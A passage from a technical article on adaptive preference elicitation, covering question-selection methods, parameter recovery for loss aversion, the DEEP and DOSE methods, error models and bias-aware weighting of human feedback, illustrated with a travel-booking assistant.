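3. Search for the separation that makes the answer as predictable as possible for someone who knows the ideal.

The first step maximises the first term of the information gain. The other two minimise the second term, and the third also leads to a moderate distance. If the assistant can only offer existing options, it shortlists pairs close to the designed pair and calculates the information gain only for those.

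In simulations, Info-Synth located the ideal more accurately than an earlier method of designing questions when σ₀ was 0.1, and about equally well when σ₀ was 0.001. The earlier method was built for a different noise model, so Nadagouda and colleagues don't consider it a perfect baseline. In a test with one randomly chosen person's preferences between text summaries, the shortlist was about as accurate as scoring every pair and much faster. These experiments compare ways of choosing questions and don't establish that real people's errors follow the formula.

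### Finding the right hypothesis despite errors

The scores so far reward learning about all the unknowns at once, but many questionnaires have a narrower purpose. Ray (2015), in *Efficient Methods for Empirical Tests of Behavioural Economics Theories*, wanted to find out which theory of risky choice best describes a person. The difference between a loss aversion of 1.8 and 2.0 then matters only if it helps to separate the theories. Ray uses equivalence class edge cutting (EC²), which Golovin and colleagues introduced in 2010.

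The method treats each list of answers that errors could produce as a separate hypothesis, under which every answer is certain. Suppose theta is either $30 or $50, and the assistant can ask about $20, $40 and $60. A person with a theta of $30 should answer yes, no, no. If they err 10% of the time, they answer no, no, no with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1%. The method keeps this second list as a "noisy copy" of the correct one, so a no to $20 removes the correct list but doesn't rule out a theta of $30. Some lists could come from either theta, and the method assigns each of these to the theta that makes it more probable.

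The method then links every list in one group with every list in the other. Lists within a group are not linked, because the assistant doesn't need to tell them apart. Each link, or edge, has a weight equal to the product of the two lists' probabilities. An answer deletes the lists that disagree with it, along with their edges, and the assistant asks the question expected to delete the most total edge weight.

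Information gain about the hypothesis can fail in this setting. For example, suppose theta and c are each high or low, with all four combinations equally likely, and the assistant only needs to know whether they match. Learning that theta is high leaves the chance of a match at 50%, so asking about theta has zero information gain. The same is true of c, yet the two answers together reveal whether they match. EC² gives the question about theta a positive score, because learning that theta is high deletes three of the four edges.

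The method's guarantee depends on a property called adaptive submodularity, which means that a question's expected benefit can only fall as answers come in. No question is then useless now but valuable later, so choosing greedily can't go too badly wrong. Ray proves that EC² needs on average at most

2·ln(1/p_min) + 1

times as many questions as the best possible plan, where p_min is the probability of the rarest combination of hypothesis and errors. If p_min is one in a thousand, the factor is about 15. With 20 available questions and a 10% error rate, the rarest pattern is that all 20 answers are wrong, and the factor exceeds 90. The guarantee therefore says little about a short questionnaire. But Ray also constructs cases with n hypotheses in which an even split needs n/2 times as many questions as necessary, and information gain about the hypothesis on the order of n/log n times as many.

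The same property saves computing time. A question's score can't rise over time, so the program can skip rescoring questions that scored low earlier, which are most of a list of 30,000. Listing all the noisy copies would still be impossible, so Ray picks the question that most increases the expected sum of the hypotheses' squared probabilities. This shortcut is exact only if the answers to all the questions would identify the true hypothesis.

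The guarantee is about reaching the conclusion that a complete set of answers would support, but that conclusion can be wrong. In Ray's simulations with realistic error rates, asking every question identified the correct hypothesis only about 90% of the time.

### Getting every pair in the right order

Developers who train AI systems on human judgements often care only about which of two responses people prefer, not by how much. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) aim to predict the preferred option in all pairs on a fixed list, with probability at least 1 − δ, from as few answers as possible.

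For a pair with feature difference d, only the sign of w·d matters. The distance of w·d from zero is called the margin, and a pair with a large margin doesn't need a precise estimate. If the assistant knew w, it would choose the share of questions λ for each pair to minimise

max over all pairs d of √(dᵀ·H⁻¹·d) / |w·d|,

where H is the average Fisher information per question under those shares. The numerator is proportional to the standard error of the estimated utility difference, and the denominator is the margin. Standard designs leave out the denominator and so try to reduce the largest standard error even if the sign is already clear.

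The method requires every margin to be above zero. This rules out exact ties, which have no correct order, but near-ties still take many answers to resolve. The assistant would need about 400 answers to recognise a $1 preference when s is $5, even at the best price.

Since w is unknown, the algorithm works in rounds. In each round it estimates w, drops the pairs whose sign is clear, and designs the next round for the rest. The confidence bound isn't valid for adaptively chosen questions, so at the end the algorithm asks all the questions from these rounds again, doubling their number, and bases its final estimate only on the new answers.

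Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler greedy rule. It asks about the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the confidence interval − |estimated utility difference|.

Suppose the travel assistant has to predict the traveller's answers to two offers, an hour earlier for $22 and one change fewer for $19. Under the posterior from the start of this section, the first is worth $19 ± $16 to the traveller after subtracting the price, and the second $1 ± $4. Asking about the hour would shrink the ellipse by 5% and asking about the change by only 2%, so a D-error rule would select the question about the hour. But the traveller almost certainly prefers the earlier flight at that price. The greedy rule scores the hour at 16 − 19 = −3 and the change at 4 − 1 = 3, so it selects the question about the change.

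The greedy rule can need far fewer answers than a rule based only on interval widths. Zhao and Jun analyse a case with n separate weights, where one is a small number ε and the others are 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the width-based rule needs n/ε² answers and the greedy rule needs n + 1/ε². With ten weights and an ε of 0.1, these formulas give 1,000 and 110.

They tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's public dataset of preferences between chatbot responses, fitting a linear model to features from a frozen language model. Averaged over 50 runs, models fitted using the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than models fitted using five alternatives. D-optimal design did well at first and then improved slowly. Uncertainty sampling, which always picks the pair with the smallest estimated margin, started slowly and nearly caught up. When the fitted models picked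 the best of eight new responses, the greedy rule's advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some confidence intervals included zero.

Zhao and Jun tested the round-based algorithm on 100 simulated pairs, 40 of which were close. After about 10,000 answers, and again after about 20,000, it had settled the sign of more pairs than any alternative. Uncertainty sampling did worst, because the close pairs all differed in much the same direction and it kept asking about them. Collecting this many answers is more practical in a large labelling project, where many people supply them, than in a conversation with one traveller.

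### Questions that can change the decision

An assistant whose only task is to book a good flight has no reason to ask 400 questions about a preference worth $1. The value of information for a question is the expected utility of the best decision after hearing the answer, minus the expected utility of the best decision now. It is zero if no answer could change the decision.

Suppose the only earlier flight costs $45 extra. With theta estimated at $41, the assistant would decline it. A yes to $41 would raise the estimate to $45.40, which barely justifies booking, so asking that question is worth only 19 cents on average. A yes to $49 is less likely but would raise the estimate to $47.90, and that question is worth 72 cents. Asking about $45 is worth 60 cents, and asking about changing planes is worth nothing. The $49 question is therefore more useful for this decision than the $41 question,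 even though the $41 question is the most informative about theta.

We can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. Knowing theta exactly would be worth $1.58 to this traveller, so no questionnaire can be worth more than that. If the earlier flight cost only $22, knowing theta exactly would be worth about two cents.

Looking only one question ahead can also make the assistant stop too early. Suppose it can avoid a change of planes for $19, and it estimates c at $20. Whatever price a question names, a single answer can't push that estimate below $19.20. No answer would change the decision, so every question has a value of zero, even though knowing c exactly would be worth 40 cents. Ray shows that, in the worst case, looking only one question ahead can be as harmful here as it is for information gain.

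Choosing questions by their approximate value of information seems to work well in ordinary recommendation tasks. *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) tested a Bayesian program that did this and stopped when the expected loss was very small. The simulated users chose from 1,000 options with three to six features and gave wrong answers 10% of the time. The program found the best option in 97 to 100% of runs, after an average of 12 questions with three features and 36 with six.

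### Assuming the wrong noise level

A wrong value of s can distort all of these scores except the simple even split, as well as the update after the answer. When s is $5, a traveller with a theta of $41 accepts $49 by mistake 17% of the time. After this mistake, an assistant with the correct s raises its estimate to $47.90, with a standard deviation of $6.60. It would now book the $45 flight, but knowing theta exactly would still be worth $1.42, so it has a reason to check.

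If the assistant wrongly assumes an s of $1, the estimate jumps to $52.70, with a standard deviation of $3.90. Perfect knowledge now seems to be worth less than a cent, so the assistant stops asking questions that might have exposed the error and books a flight that the traveller doesn't want at that price.

Assuming too much noise is usually safer, but it can make the assistant undervalue a useful question. With an assumed s of $10, a yes to $49 would raise the estimate only to $44.80, just short of $45, so the assistant would value the question at zero when it is really worth 72 cents.

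The most extreme assumption is that people never err. The polyhedral method makes this assumption, and it fell furthest behind the ellipsoidal method when errors were frequent. Escamocher and colleagues found a larger effect with a rule that minimises worst-case regret and treats every answer as correct. When 10% of answers were wrong, the rule stopped after only 5 to 17 questions on average and found the best option in 28 to 60% of runs.

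Their own method doesn't need an exact error rate. It draws thousands of possible weight vectors, counts how many answers each one contradicts, and keeps those with at most two more contradictions than the lowest count. It stops when all the remaining vectors give the same best option. But the margin of two is still an assumption about noise. In a test with four features, the method found the best option in every run at error rates up to 15%, in 94% of runs at 20%, and in 88% at 25%. A wider margin should restore the accuracy but require more questions.

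## How well are parameters recovered in simulations and with real respondents?

The formulas for precision assume long questionnaires and well-placed questions. To find out how accurately a particular short questionnaire recovers parameters, researchers run a parameter recovery test. They pick parameter values, simulate answers from them, fit the model to those answers and compare the estimates with the values they picked. The travel assistant's developers could set theta to $41 and s to $5, then simulate 25 answers and estimate both parameters from them, repeating this a thousand times. Comparing the average estimates with the true values would show the bias, and the spread of the estimates would show the typical error. They would then repeat the test with other values, because the questionnaire may be more accurate for some travellers than for others.

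In a simulation, researchers know the true parameter values, which they never do with a real person. But the simulated people follow the fitted model exactly, so passing a recovery test is only a minimum requirement. Recovery can also vary a lot between parameters of the same model. *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex* reports that recovery succeeded in more than 78% of simulations for every parameter of its choice model except the one describing the effect of learning over time, for which it succeeded in 44%.

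### Loss aversion from coin flips

A person is loss averse if losing an amount of money matters more to them than winning it. A popular test offers a series of coin flips, such as winning $20 on heads and losing $10 on tails, and asks whether the person would accept each one. In the simplest model,

log-odds of accepting = b + β·(gain − λ·loss).

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a yes to the chance of a no. The parameter λ is loss aversion, and someone with a λ of 2 and no bias is indifferent to the flip above. The bias b is a readiness to accept gambles whatever the amounts. The consistency parameter β here also absorbs the weight the person gives to a 50% chance.

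Walasek and Stewart, in *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual's Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, tested how well this model recovers its own parameters. Their first simulation used 100 gambles, with every combination of gains and losses from $2 to $20 in steps of $2. They simulated 50 questionnaires for each of 6,586 combinations of parameter values. They had already excluded the hardest cases, in which the chance of accepting hardly varied between gambles.

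When the true λ was 2.25, a value often cited for the typical person, the estimate was below 1.99 in 30% of cases and above 2.62 in another 30%. If the errors were roughly normal, the standard error would be about 0.6.

In the second simulation, 50 simulated people had the same parameters, with a λ of 1.26, and the number of questions varied. The interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the estimates, was 0.21 with 64 questions, 0.15 with 128 and 0.07 with 640. The range shrank at about the usual rate, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions. Starting from 0.21, that rate gives 0.148 with 128 questions and 0.066 with 640. With 3,840 questions, the most in the simulation, the range should be about 0.03.

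λ is identified, and more answers improve the estimate at the usual rate. Walasek and Stewart call the recovery poor even with more than a thousand questions, but whether it is poor depends on the purpose. With 640 questions, half of the estimates lie within a band whose width is about 6% of λ, which would be good enough for most uses. But most published studies they reviewed used between 64 and 256 questions, and a travel assistant can't ask that many.

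The estimates are less precise at λ = 2.25 than at λ = 1.26, partly because of how λ enters the model. When the loss is plotted against the gain, the gambles to which a person is indifferent form a straight line with slope 1/λ. A small error in the slope produces an error in λ that is about λ² times as large, so the same slope error leads to an error in λ about three times as large at 2.25 as at 1.26. The first simulation also included people who answered much less consistently than those in the second.

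### Why the share of accepted gambles is easier

Walasek and Stewart recovered one quantity almost perfectly: the area of the plot in which a person accepts gambles. If the gambles cover the plot evenly, this area is the share of them that the person accepts. With 64 questions, its interquartile range was only 0.04.

The table shows why by comparing the person from the second simulation, who has a λ of 1.26 and a bias of 0.22, with someone who has the same β but a λ of 1.5 and a bias of 2.64. It lists the largest loss each would risk at different gains if neither made errors.

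| Possible gain | λ = 1.26, b = 0.22 | λ = 1.5, b = 2.64 |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | $6.50 | $7.20 |
| $12 | $9.70 | $9.80 |
| $16 | $12.90 | $12.50 |
| $20 | $16.00 | $15.20 |

The second person is more loss averse but also more willing to gamble, and the two differences nearly cancel out. The 64 gambles in the simulation had gains and losses between $6 and $20 in steps of $2. Without errors, the first person would accept 23 of them and the second 21. With errors, even these two disagreements are hard to detect, because both gambles are close to the point of indifference. Pivoting the indifference line about its middle can change λ and b a lot while barely changing the number of accepted gambles.

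The count varies little from one questionnaire to the next. Under this model, its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of P(1 − P) over all the gambles, which is about 1.7 out of 64 for the first person. The interquartile range should therefore be about 0.04, which matches the simulation result.

Most of the uncertainty about λ comes from this pivoting. The Fisher information formulas give a standard error of about 0.18 for λ with these 64 gambles, close to the 0.15 in the simulation. If the bias b were known, the standard error would be only about 0.05, so not knowing b reduces precision as much as discarding nine in ten answers.

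Many models set the bias b to zero. When Walasek and Stewart fitted models with and without b to data from real people in their earlier experiments, leaving it out made the fit significantly worse for 15 to 48% of participants, depending on the experiment. Setting b to zero would then shift the estimate of λ.

They recommend counting accepted gambles instead of estimating λ with this task, but warn that the count applies only to the same range of gambles. The two people in the table accept almost the same gambles up to $20. Offered a gain of $100, the first would risk about $79 and the second about $68, and the count doesn't reflect this difference. The count is a stable summary of answers to a questionnaire, but a full description of a person's preferences must also cover offers that weren't in it.

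The travel assistant would run into the same problem if travellers disliked any change to a booking. Suppose one traveller would pay $41 an hour to arrive earlier, and another would pay $46 an hour but needs $10 of extra benefit to accept any change. Both would pay up to $82 to arrive two hours earlier. If the assistant only ever offers two hours, it can learn the $82 precisely but can't separate the hourly value from the dislike of changing. Offers of one hour and eight hours would let it estimate each.

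The same pattern appears in other models. *Cognitive effort and active inference* simulated a mental-effort task and found good recovery of the motivation to make an effort but poor recovery of the effort that the task demanded. Recovery was much more reliable for the difference between the two than for the separate values.

### When a preference parameter changes the scale

The consistency parameter β can trade off with other parameters too. In *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2020) argue that this is especially likely in models that combine a curved value function with a probabilistic choice rule such as the logit. They found strong correlations between the two sets of parameters in models of risky choice, categorization and memory.

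Prospect theory, the model of risky choice that they examined, values a gain of x dollars at x^α, where a smaller α means extra dollars matter less. The values of $20 and $10 differ by 4.7 units when α is 0.8, but by only 1.3 when α is 0.5. For the model to predict equally consistent choices between those two amounts, β must be about 3.6 times as large with the smaller α. A fitting program that sets α too low can therefore make up for much of the mistake by setting β too high.

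A person's β therefore reflects more than how carefully they answer, and their α reflects more than their attitude to money. In simulations, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues found that the correlations made estimates less accurate and made it harder to detect differences between groups, or links between a parameter and something outside the questionnaire.

To fix this, they suggest changing the error model, either by using a constant error rate or by putting the randomness in the preference parameter itself, as in Apesteguia and Ballester's random parameter model. In both cases, how often people err does not depend on the size of the utility differences, so α and β no longer jointly determine the error rate.

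Walasek and Stewart argue, however, without testing this in simulations, that the loss aversion parameter λ would be just as hard to estimate with a constant error rate or normally distributed errors. The two views are compatible because they concern different trade-offs. Changing the error model can separate a curve from its scale, but a line that can pivot needs questions that determine where its ends lie.

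The scale effect also makes recovery depend on a parameter's true value. In *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation*, Sloman, Broomell and Kusuma (2020) simulated 300 people who each answered 200 random questions about gambles. They set α to 0.2 for a third of the people, 0.5 for another third and 0.8 for the rest, and fixed the other parameters at known values. The estimates of α were least scattered when its true value was 0.8 and most scattered when it was 0.2.

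This happens because, under their settings, choices at low values of α look like coin tosses, as they do with extreme risk aversion in the earlier example. In a choice between a 50% chance of $20 and an 80% chance of $10, raising α from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the probability of taking the riskier gamble from 60% to 68%, but raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 changes that probability by less than half a percentage point.

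Sloman and colleagues then selected the 200 of 1,000 questions that best distinguished values of α between 0.1 and 0.3. The estimates became more precise for α = 0.2 and 0.5, but slightly less precise for α = 0.8. The designer of a fixed questionnaire has to decide in advance which people it should measure well. Sloman and colleagues suggest that an adaptive questionnaire could make that decision unnecessary.

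The travel assistant avoids this difficulty by measuring theta in dollars, but that won't help if theta and another parameter, like the traveller's dislike of changing a booking, always appear together.

### DEEP: 16 questions and a population

*Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, or DEEP, is the hierarchical Bayes method that uses information from other respondents. Toubia and colleagues estimated three parameters of prospect theory from 16 choices between gambles and two parameters of patience from 20 choices between earlier and later payments.

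After each answer, the program finds the peak of the posterior and picks the question that should make the posterior curve most steeply around that peak, measured by the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives. This is close to picking the question with the smallest expected D-error. To avoid delays, Toubia and colleagues worked out every possible path in advance and stored the questions in a table, which had 65,535 rows for the gambles and over a million for the payments. While choosing questions, the program uses fixed guesses about the average person and β. It estimates the population and everyone's parameters together only after all the answers are in.

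Their online study compared adaptive questions with price lists, on which people mark the row where their preference switches. Everyone first stated the most they would pay for eight other gambles, or the amounts that would make them indifferent between earlier and later payments. The table shows the median person's average error when the fitted parameters were used to predict those amounts.

| Method | People | Questions | Median prediction error | Average time |
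|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEEP, gambles | 125 | 16 choices | $8.40 | 2.95 minutes |
| Price lists, gambles | 128 | 3 lists with 35 rows | $12.83 | 3.26 minutes |
| DEEP, payments | 150 | 20 choices | $17.31 | 2.42 minutes |
| Price lists, payments | 146 | 75 choices | $17.43 | 4.04 minutes |

The error was about a third smaller for gambles. For payments, 20 adaptive choices did as well as 75 fixed ones. Stated amounts also contain errors, so some of the error in the table would remain even if the parameters were recovered perfectly.

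The standard deviation of the loss aversion estimates across people was 0.69 with DEEP and 4.14 with the price lists. Neither number is a reliable measure of how much the population truly varies. Errors in separate estimates make people look more varied than they are, while hierarchical Bayes pulls estimates together and makes people look too similar. In the earlier example, where theta had an average of $25 and a true standard deviation of $10, estimates from each person's own answers would have a standard deviation of $12.80, and the combined estimates would have one of $7.80.

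Some of the fitted parameters were also strongly correlated across people. For gambles, people whose value function was closer to a straight line tended to have lower loss aversion (correlation −0.67). Toubia and colleagues suggest that some people use more rational strategies, which would affect both parameters. But part of the correlation could come from the fitting. In their model, a loss of $20 counts for λ·20^σ, where λ is loss aversion and σ is the exponent of the value function, so a higher σ and a lower λ can leave that penalty unchanged.

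For payments, people who put extra weight on the present also discounted the future more steeply. This time, a trade-off between the two estimates is a poor explanation. Either trait could lead someone to prefer an immediate payment, so a program that overestimates one should tend to underestimate the other, which would produce the opposite correlation. The observed correlation was also similar with both sets of questions, so it more likely reflects a real difference between people.

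### DOSE: 20 questions chosen for information

In *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) report that their method is about twice as accurate as established ones in simulations. DOSE selects each question to maximize expected information gain, and it also estimates how consistently each person chooses. The questions are simple, typically a choice between a 50/50 gamble and a sure amount.

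*Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2018), an earlier account of the method, explains what "twice as accurate" means. Its first test used answers from 120 participants in two laboratory experiments, each of whom had answered 140 questions. DOSE picked 20 of the 140 questions for each person, in an order that depended on the person's answers, and these captured most of the information in the full set. The result is encouraging, but the test compares estimates from 20 answers with estimates from all 140, which include those 20, so both could be wrong in the same way.

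The second test used 10,000 simulated people whose true parameters were known, created from the distribution of parameters among the 120 participants. It generated their choices in several kinds of questionnaire and measured how far each estimate was from the true value. DOSE's errors were at most half as large as those from price lists or from a lottery menu, where people pick their favourite from a short list of gambles. This improvement is equivalent to asking about four times as many questions.

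The result applies to simulated people who resemble laboratory participants and whose preferences have the form that the model assumes. The factor of two compares each method's questions and analysis together, and the established methods might do better with more questions or a better analysis. A good part of the difference may come from how the answers are analysed, as in the simulations by Toubia, Hauser and Garcia.

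Chapman and colleagues also gave DOSE to a representative sample of 2,000 people in the United States and repeated the survey six months later. DOSE's estimates of risk aversion and patience were more stable than those from price lists. Less consistent people had less stable estimates with price lists, but not with DOSE. This suggests that much of the apparent change in people's preferences over six months was noise in the price-list measurements, although, as with repeated answers, stability doesn't prove accuracy.

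The survey gives some evidence that estimates from short Bayesian questionnaires do not mostly repeat the prior. The median loss aversion was 0.98, and about half of the population was loss tolerant, meaning that gains mattered more to them than losses. A later version of *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2019) describes an almost exact replication with 369 students, whose median was 1.84 and of whom only 10% were loss tolerant. If the prior had determined the estimates, the two groups should have looked alike.

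The fitted model matched 88% of the survey choices, but this is a lenient test because its parameters were fitted to those same choices. A model in which people treated their $10 starting payment as the dividing line between gains and losses matched only 53.5%, so the choices contain enough information to reject a bad model.

### How well the noise is recovered

The consistency parameter, β, is harder to recover than the average estimates suggest. In Walasek and Stewart's second simulation, the true β was 0.97, but the estimates from 64 questions had an interquartile range of 0.56. With that many answers, the ideal two-price design would give a standard error of about 21% of β, roughly half the spread of the simulated estimates. Most of the 64 gambles were too easy to produce the mistakes needed to estimate β.

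DEEP avoids the problem by estimating a single β for everyone. Its 125 respondents gave 2,000 answers about gambles, which is plenty for estimating one number. But if some people are much more erratic than others, a shared β is too high for the erratic people and too low for the careful ones. The program may then fit an erratic person's contradictory answers by assigning that person unusual preferences.

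DOSE estimates each person's consistency, but with about 20 questions the estimate is rough. Even if every question used one of the two best prices for learning theta and s together, the standard error of s would be about 38%. Questions about risk and loss aversion involve more unknowns, which must be estimated from the same answers.

A rough estimate of consistency can still be useful for sorting people. Chapman and colleagues found no significant link between cognitive ability and risk aversion when they measured risk aversion with price lists. Among the people whom DOSE classed as consistent, however, the price lists showed much the same link as DOSE, with more able people being less risk averse. Because the price lists were separate questions, this is better evidence that the sorting is useful than a high consistency score alone.

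### What better questions and priors can repair

Much of the imprecision that Walasek and Stewart found comes from asking everyone the same grid of gambles. For their simulated person, 64 gambles gave only about as much information about the height of the indifference line as 12 questions placed exactly on it. The line's slope is easiest to learn from questions at its two ends. Asking 64 questions, half with a gain of $6 and half with a gain of $20, and with losses set at the person's indifference points, would reduce the standard error of λ from about 0.18 to 0.05. With only 20 such questions, it would be about 0.08.

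An assistant could place the questions that well only if it already knew the line, so a real questionnaire will gain less. But the calculation shows that well-chosen questions can weaken a trade-off between two parameters, so the trade-off isn't always fixed by the model. A program that maximises information about both parameters will look for such questions.

Walasek and Stewart object to this remedy. They cite experiments in which the range of gains and losses affected the estimated loss aversion, and others in which two random halves of the same questions gave parameters that were only weakly correlated. They conclude that everyone must answer the same set of questions, because people who receive different questions aren't comparable if the questions influence the estimates. This objection matters most for research that compares people. It matters less for an assistant that serves one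 traveller, although its estimate must still hold for real flights, not only its own questions.

Asking everyone the same questions doesn't make the comparison fair either, because a fixed set measures some people more precisely than others, as simulations by Sloman and colleagues show. A researcher has to weigh that unequal precision against the risk that different questions shift people's answers.

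Population priors also help, mainly by ruling out extreme estimates. Without a prior, the standard error is about 0.6 at a λ of 2.25. If loss aversion varies across people with a standard deviation of 1.22, as in one study that Walasek and Stewart cite, a normal prior with that spread would reduce the typical error only from 0.60 to 0.54. If people varied as little as the DEEP estimates do, the error would fall to 0.45. Neither error is small enough to tell a person with a λ of 2 from one with a λ of 2.5.

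Estimating a group average requires much less precision per person. In the second simulation, individual estimates had a standard deviation of 0.15, so the average of 50 people has a standard error of 0.15/√50, or about 0.02. Walasek and Stewart therefore consider the task acceptable for estimating a population average, as long as enough people take part.

Correlations between a parameter and another measure of a person are harder to recover. Walasek and Stewart simulated studies in which true loss aversion had a correlation of 0.65 with a measure of brain activity. When they used estimated loss aversion and 15 to 35 participants, the median correlation was only 0.10, and individual results ranged from −0.73 to 0.77. This drop is surprisingly large. Loss aversion varied by 1.22 between people, so a typical error of 0.6 for everyone would lower the correlation only to about 0.58. The result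 must therefore depend on much larger errors elsewhere in the range or on details of the resampling. Estimation error does lower the correlation, but 0.10 is a poor guide to how far it would fall in other studies.

Adaptive methods have found such links where standard ones missed them. Besides the result on cognitive ability, Toubia and colleagues describe a study of 244 homeowners in which DEEP's estimates showed that people who owed more than their home was worth were less patient than the others, while a standard questionnaire showed no difference. Less noisy estimates would be expected to reveal more links, though finding more links doesn't prove that the estimates are right.

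These repairs don't help if the model of how people answer is wrong. Belzil and Jagelka (2025) estimate in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions* that ignoring errors due to inattention in a common but fairly complex task biases the median person's estimated risk aversion by 50%. An ordinary recovery test can't reveal this bias, because it simulates people with the same error model that it then fits. The travel assistant's developers could test for it by simulating travellers who answer 10% of questions at random, fitting the plain logit model to their answers, and checking how far the estimate of theta moves.

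## What if the errors are not independent random slips?

Random slips push the estimate of theta up about as often as down, so they largely cancel out as answers accumulate, but errors that always push the same way do not. Suppose the traveller would pay $41 to arrive an hour earlier if they thought about what they could do with the hour, but they habitually undervalue travel time by about a quarter. They then answer every question as if theta were about $31.

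More questions make the assistant more confident in the wrong value. With an s of $5, the reported standard error falls from $2 after 25 well-placed questions to $1 after 100, but the typical error falls only from $10.20 to $10.05. A 95% interval contains $41 about 11% of the time after 10 questions and about 0.1% of the time after 25.

Repeating questions won't expose the bias, because an unbiased traveller with a theta of $31 would give the same answers. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in people who learn more readily from good news than from bad. An observer who only watches can't tell such a person from an unbiased one in a rescaled environment.

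The assistant can learn more by varying how it words its questions. It could use "an hour earlier" in half of them and "home at six instead of seven" in the other half. If the indifference point moves from $31 to $41, the wording affects the answers. But someone still has to decide which wording brings out what the traveller really wants.

### Features that people overlook

People may also answer without noticing part of the question. Suppose a traveller would pay c = $20 to avoid a change of planes, and the assistant offers a flight that lands an hour earlier, costs $30 more and adds a change. The offer is worth 41 − 30 − 20 = −$9 to the traveller, who would accept it 14% of the time if they noticed the change. If they miss the change, the offer seems to be worth $11, and they accept it 90% of the time. A traveller who misses the change half the time is equally likely to accept or refuse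 when the extra fare is $31, rather than the $21 it would be if they always noticed. An assistant that already knows theta would therefore estimate c at $10, half its true value.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give each feature its own consistency parameter, which can change from question to question:

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βⱼ·wⱼ·dⱼ)),

where wⱼ is the weight of feature j and dⱼ is the difference between the options on that feature. A βⱼ of zero means that the person ignored the feature.

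We can't estimate these parameters from the answers alone, because each βⱼ appears only in a product with wⱼ. For example, someone who overlooks plane changes answers like someone who doesn't mind them. Merker and colleagues therefore assume values for the parameters and try to get people to answer in line with them. Their robot tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to focus on those. It then gives these features the normal β and all the others a β of zero.

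The robot uses earlier demonstrations of the task to decide what to ask about. It keeps what it learned about features that the person taught well, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that features a language model labels irrelevant have weights near zero. Together, these form the prior, and the robot picks the questions with the highest expected information gain.

Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying either a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop. The simulated teachers neglected one or two of the four relevant features. The score was the true reward of the 20 movements that the robot rated best. With the new prior, the score was 13.0% higher than with the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in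 one combination.

Asking people to focus had mixed results in the simulations. When the teacher had neglected only one feature, the request helped at first and then made the estimates worse. Answers about a single feature don't show how to weigh it against the others.

In a study of 12 people, both the prior and the request to focus significantly improved the robot's estimates after ten questions, and they worked better together. People also found the questions easier with the request. But the researchers told participants what the robot should care about, and told the robot which feature had been neglected. The study therefore shows that people can convey a goal they have been given when the robot knows which feature it has neglected. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, which is what an assistant needs to learn about theta and c.

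### Trusting some answers less than others

An assistant could also lower β for the particular answers it suspects. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this when training language models on human feedback. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice, and the program sets

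β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·(τ − D))),

where τ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. For example, if k is 10 and τ is 0.5, β is 0.95 for a choice with a D of 0.2 and 0.05 for one with a D of 0.8. The judge looks at the chosen answer as well as the question, so a sensible answer to a misleading question keeps its full weight.

Horter and colleagues took about 29,000 test questions covering 29 biases, paired an unbiased answer to each question with a biased one, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model. The table shows how often that language model gave the unbiased answer.

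| Training | Unbiased answers |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 42.4% |
| Biased labels, same β for every comparison | about 1.7% |
| Biased labels, β set for each comparison | 67.6% |

Using the same β for every label can't correct a systematic bias. If people choose the biased answer 75% of the time, the fitted reward difference is ln(3)/β, which favours that answer for every positive β. Giving biased labels a β of 0.05 and unbiased labels a β of 0.95 reverses the fitted preference, because three biased labels together then carry less weight than one unbiased label.

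The gain depends on how accurately the judge detects each bias. For the 21 biases it detected with over 85% accuracy, the share of unbiased answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the share rose by at most one point. The labels were also simulated, and every question had a correct answer, unlike the question of what an hour is worth to a traveller. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say risks paternalism.

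A lower β also only reduces an answer's weight, without correcting any bias in it. If the traveller underrates time in every answer, lowering β for all of them widens the interval around $31 but doesn't move its centre to $41.

### A crowd fitted as one noisy person

Developers often pool answers from many people and fit a single utility function, which treats disagreement between people as noise. Suppose travellers' thetas average $41 with a standard deviation of $20, and each traveller has an s of $5. A logit model fitted to the pooled answers would put s at about $13, although no traveller is that erratic. The fitted s would also be too high for a single traveller who values an hour at $60 on business and $22 on holiday, if the assistant doesn't know which kind of trip each answer is about.

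Pooling answers can also produce the wrong preference. Suppose an employer wants a single rule for booking an earlier flight. At the price on offer, 70% of staff would be $5 better off with the flight and 30% would be $15 worse off. The average effect is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 15 = −$1, so the flight does more harm than good. But with an s of $5, 73% of the first group and 5% of the second say yes. Overall, 53% of the answers are yes, so the fitted model recommends the flight. If the second group lost $100 each, the average loss would be $26.50, but 51% of the answers would still be yes.

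The proportions come from an example in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), *The Sign Estimator*. They show that when the feature differences are normally distributed, the pooled fit points in the direction of a weighted average of people's weight vectors. Each person's share is proportional to their average of P(1 − P) over the questions, which is largest for people who are often undecided and close to zero for people with very strong preferences.

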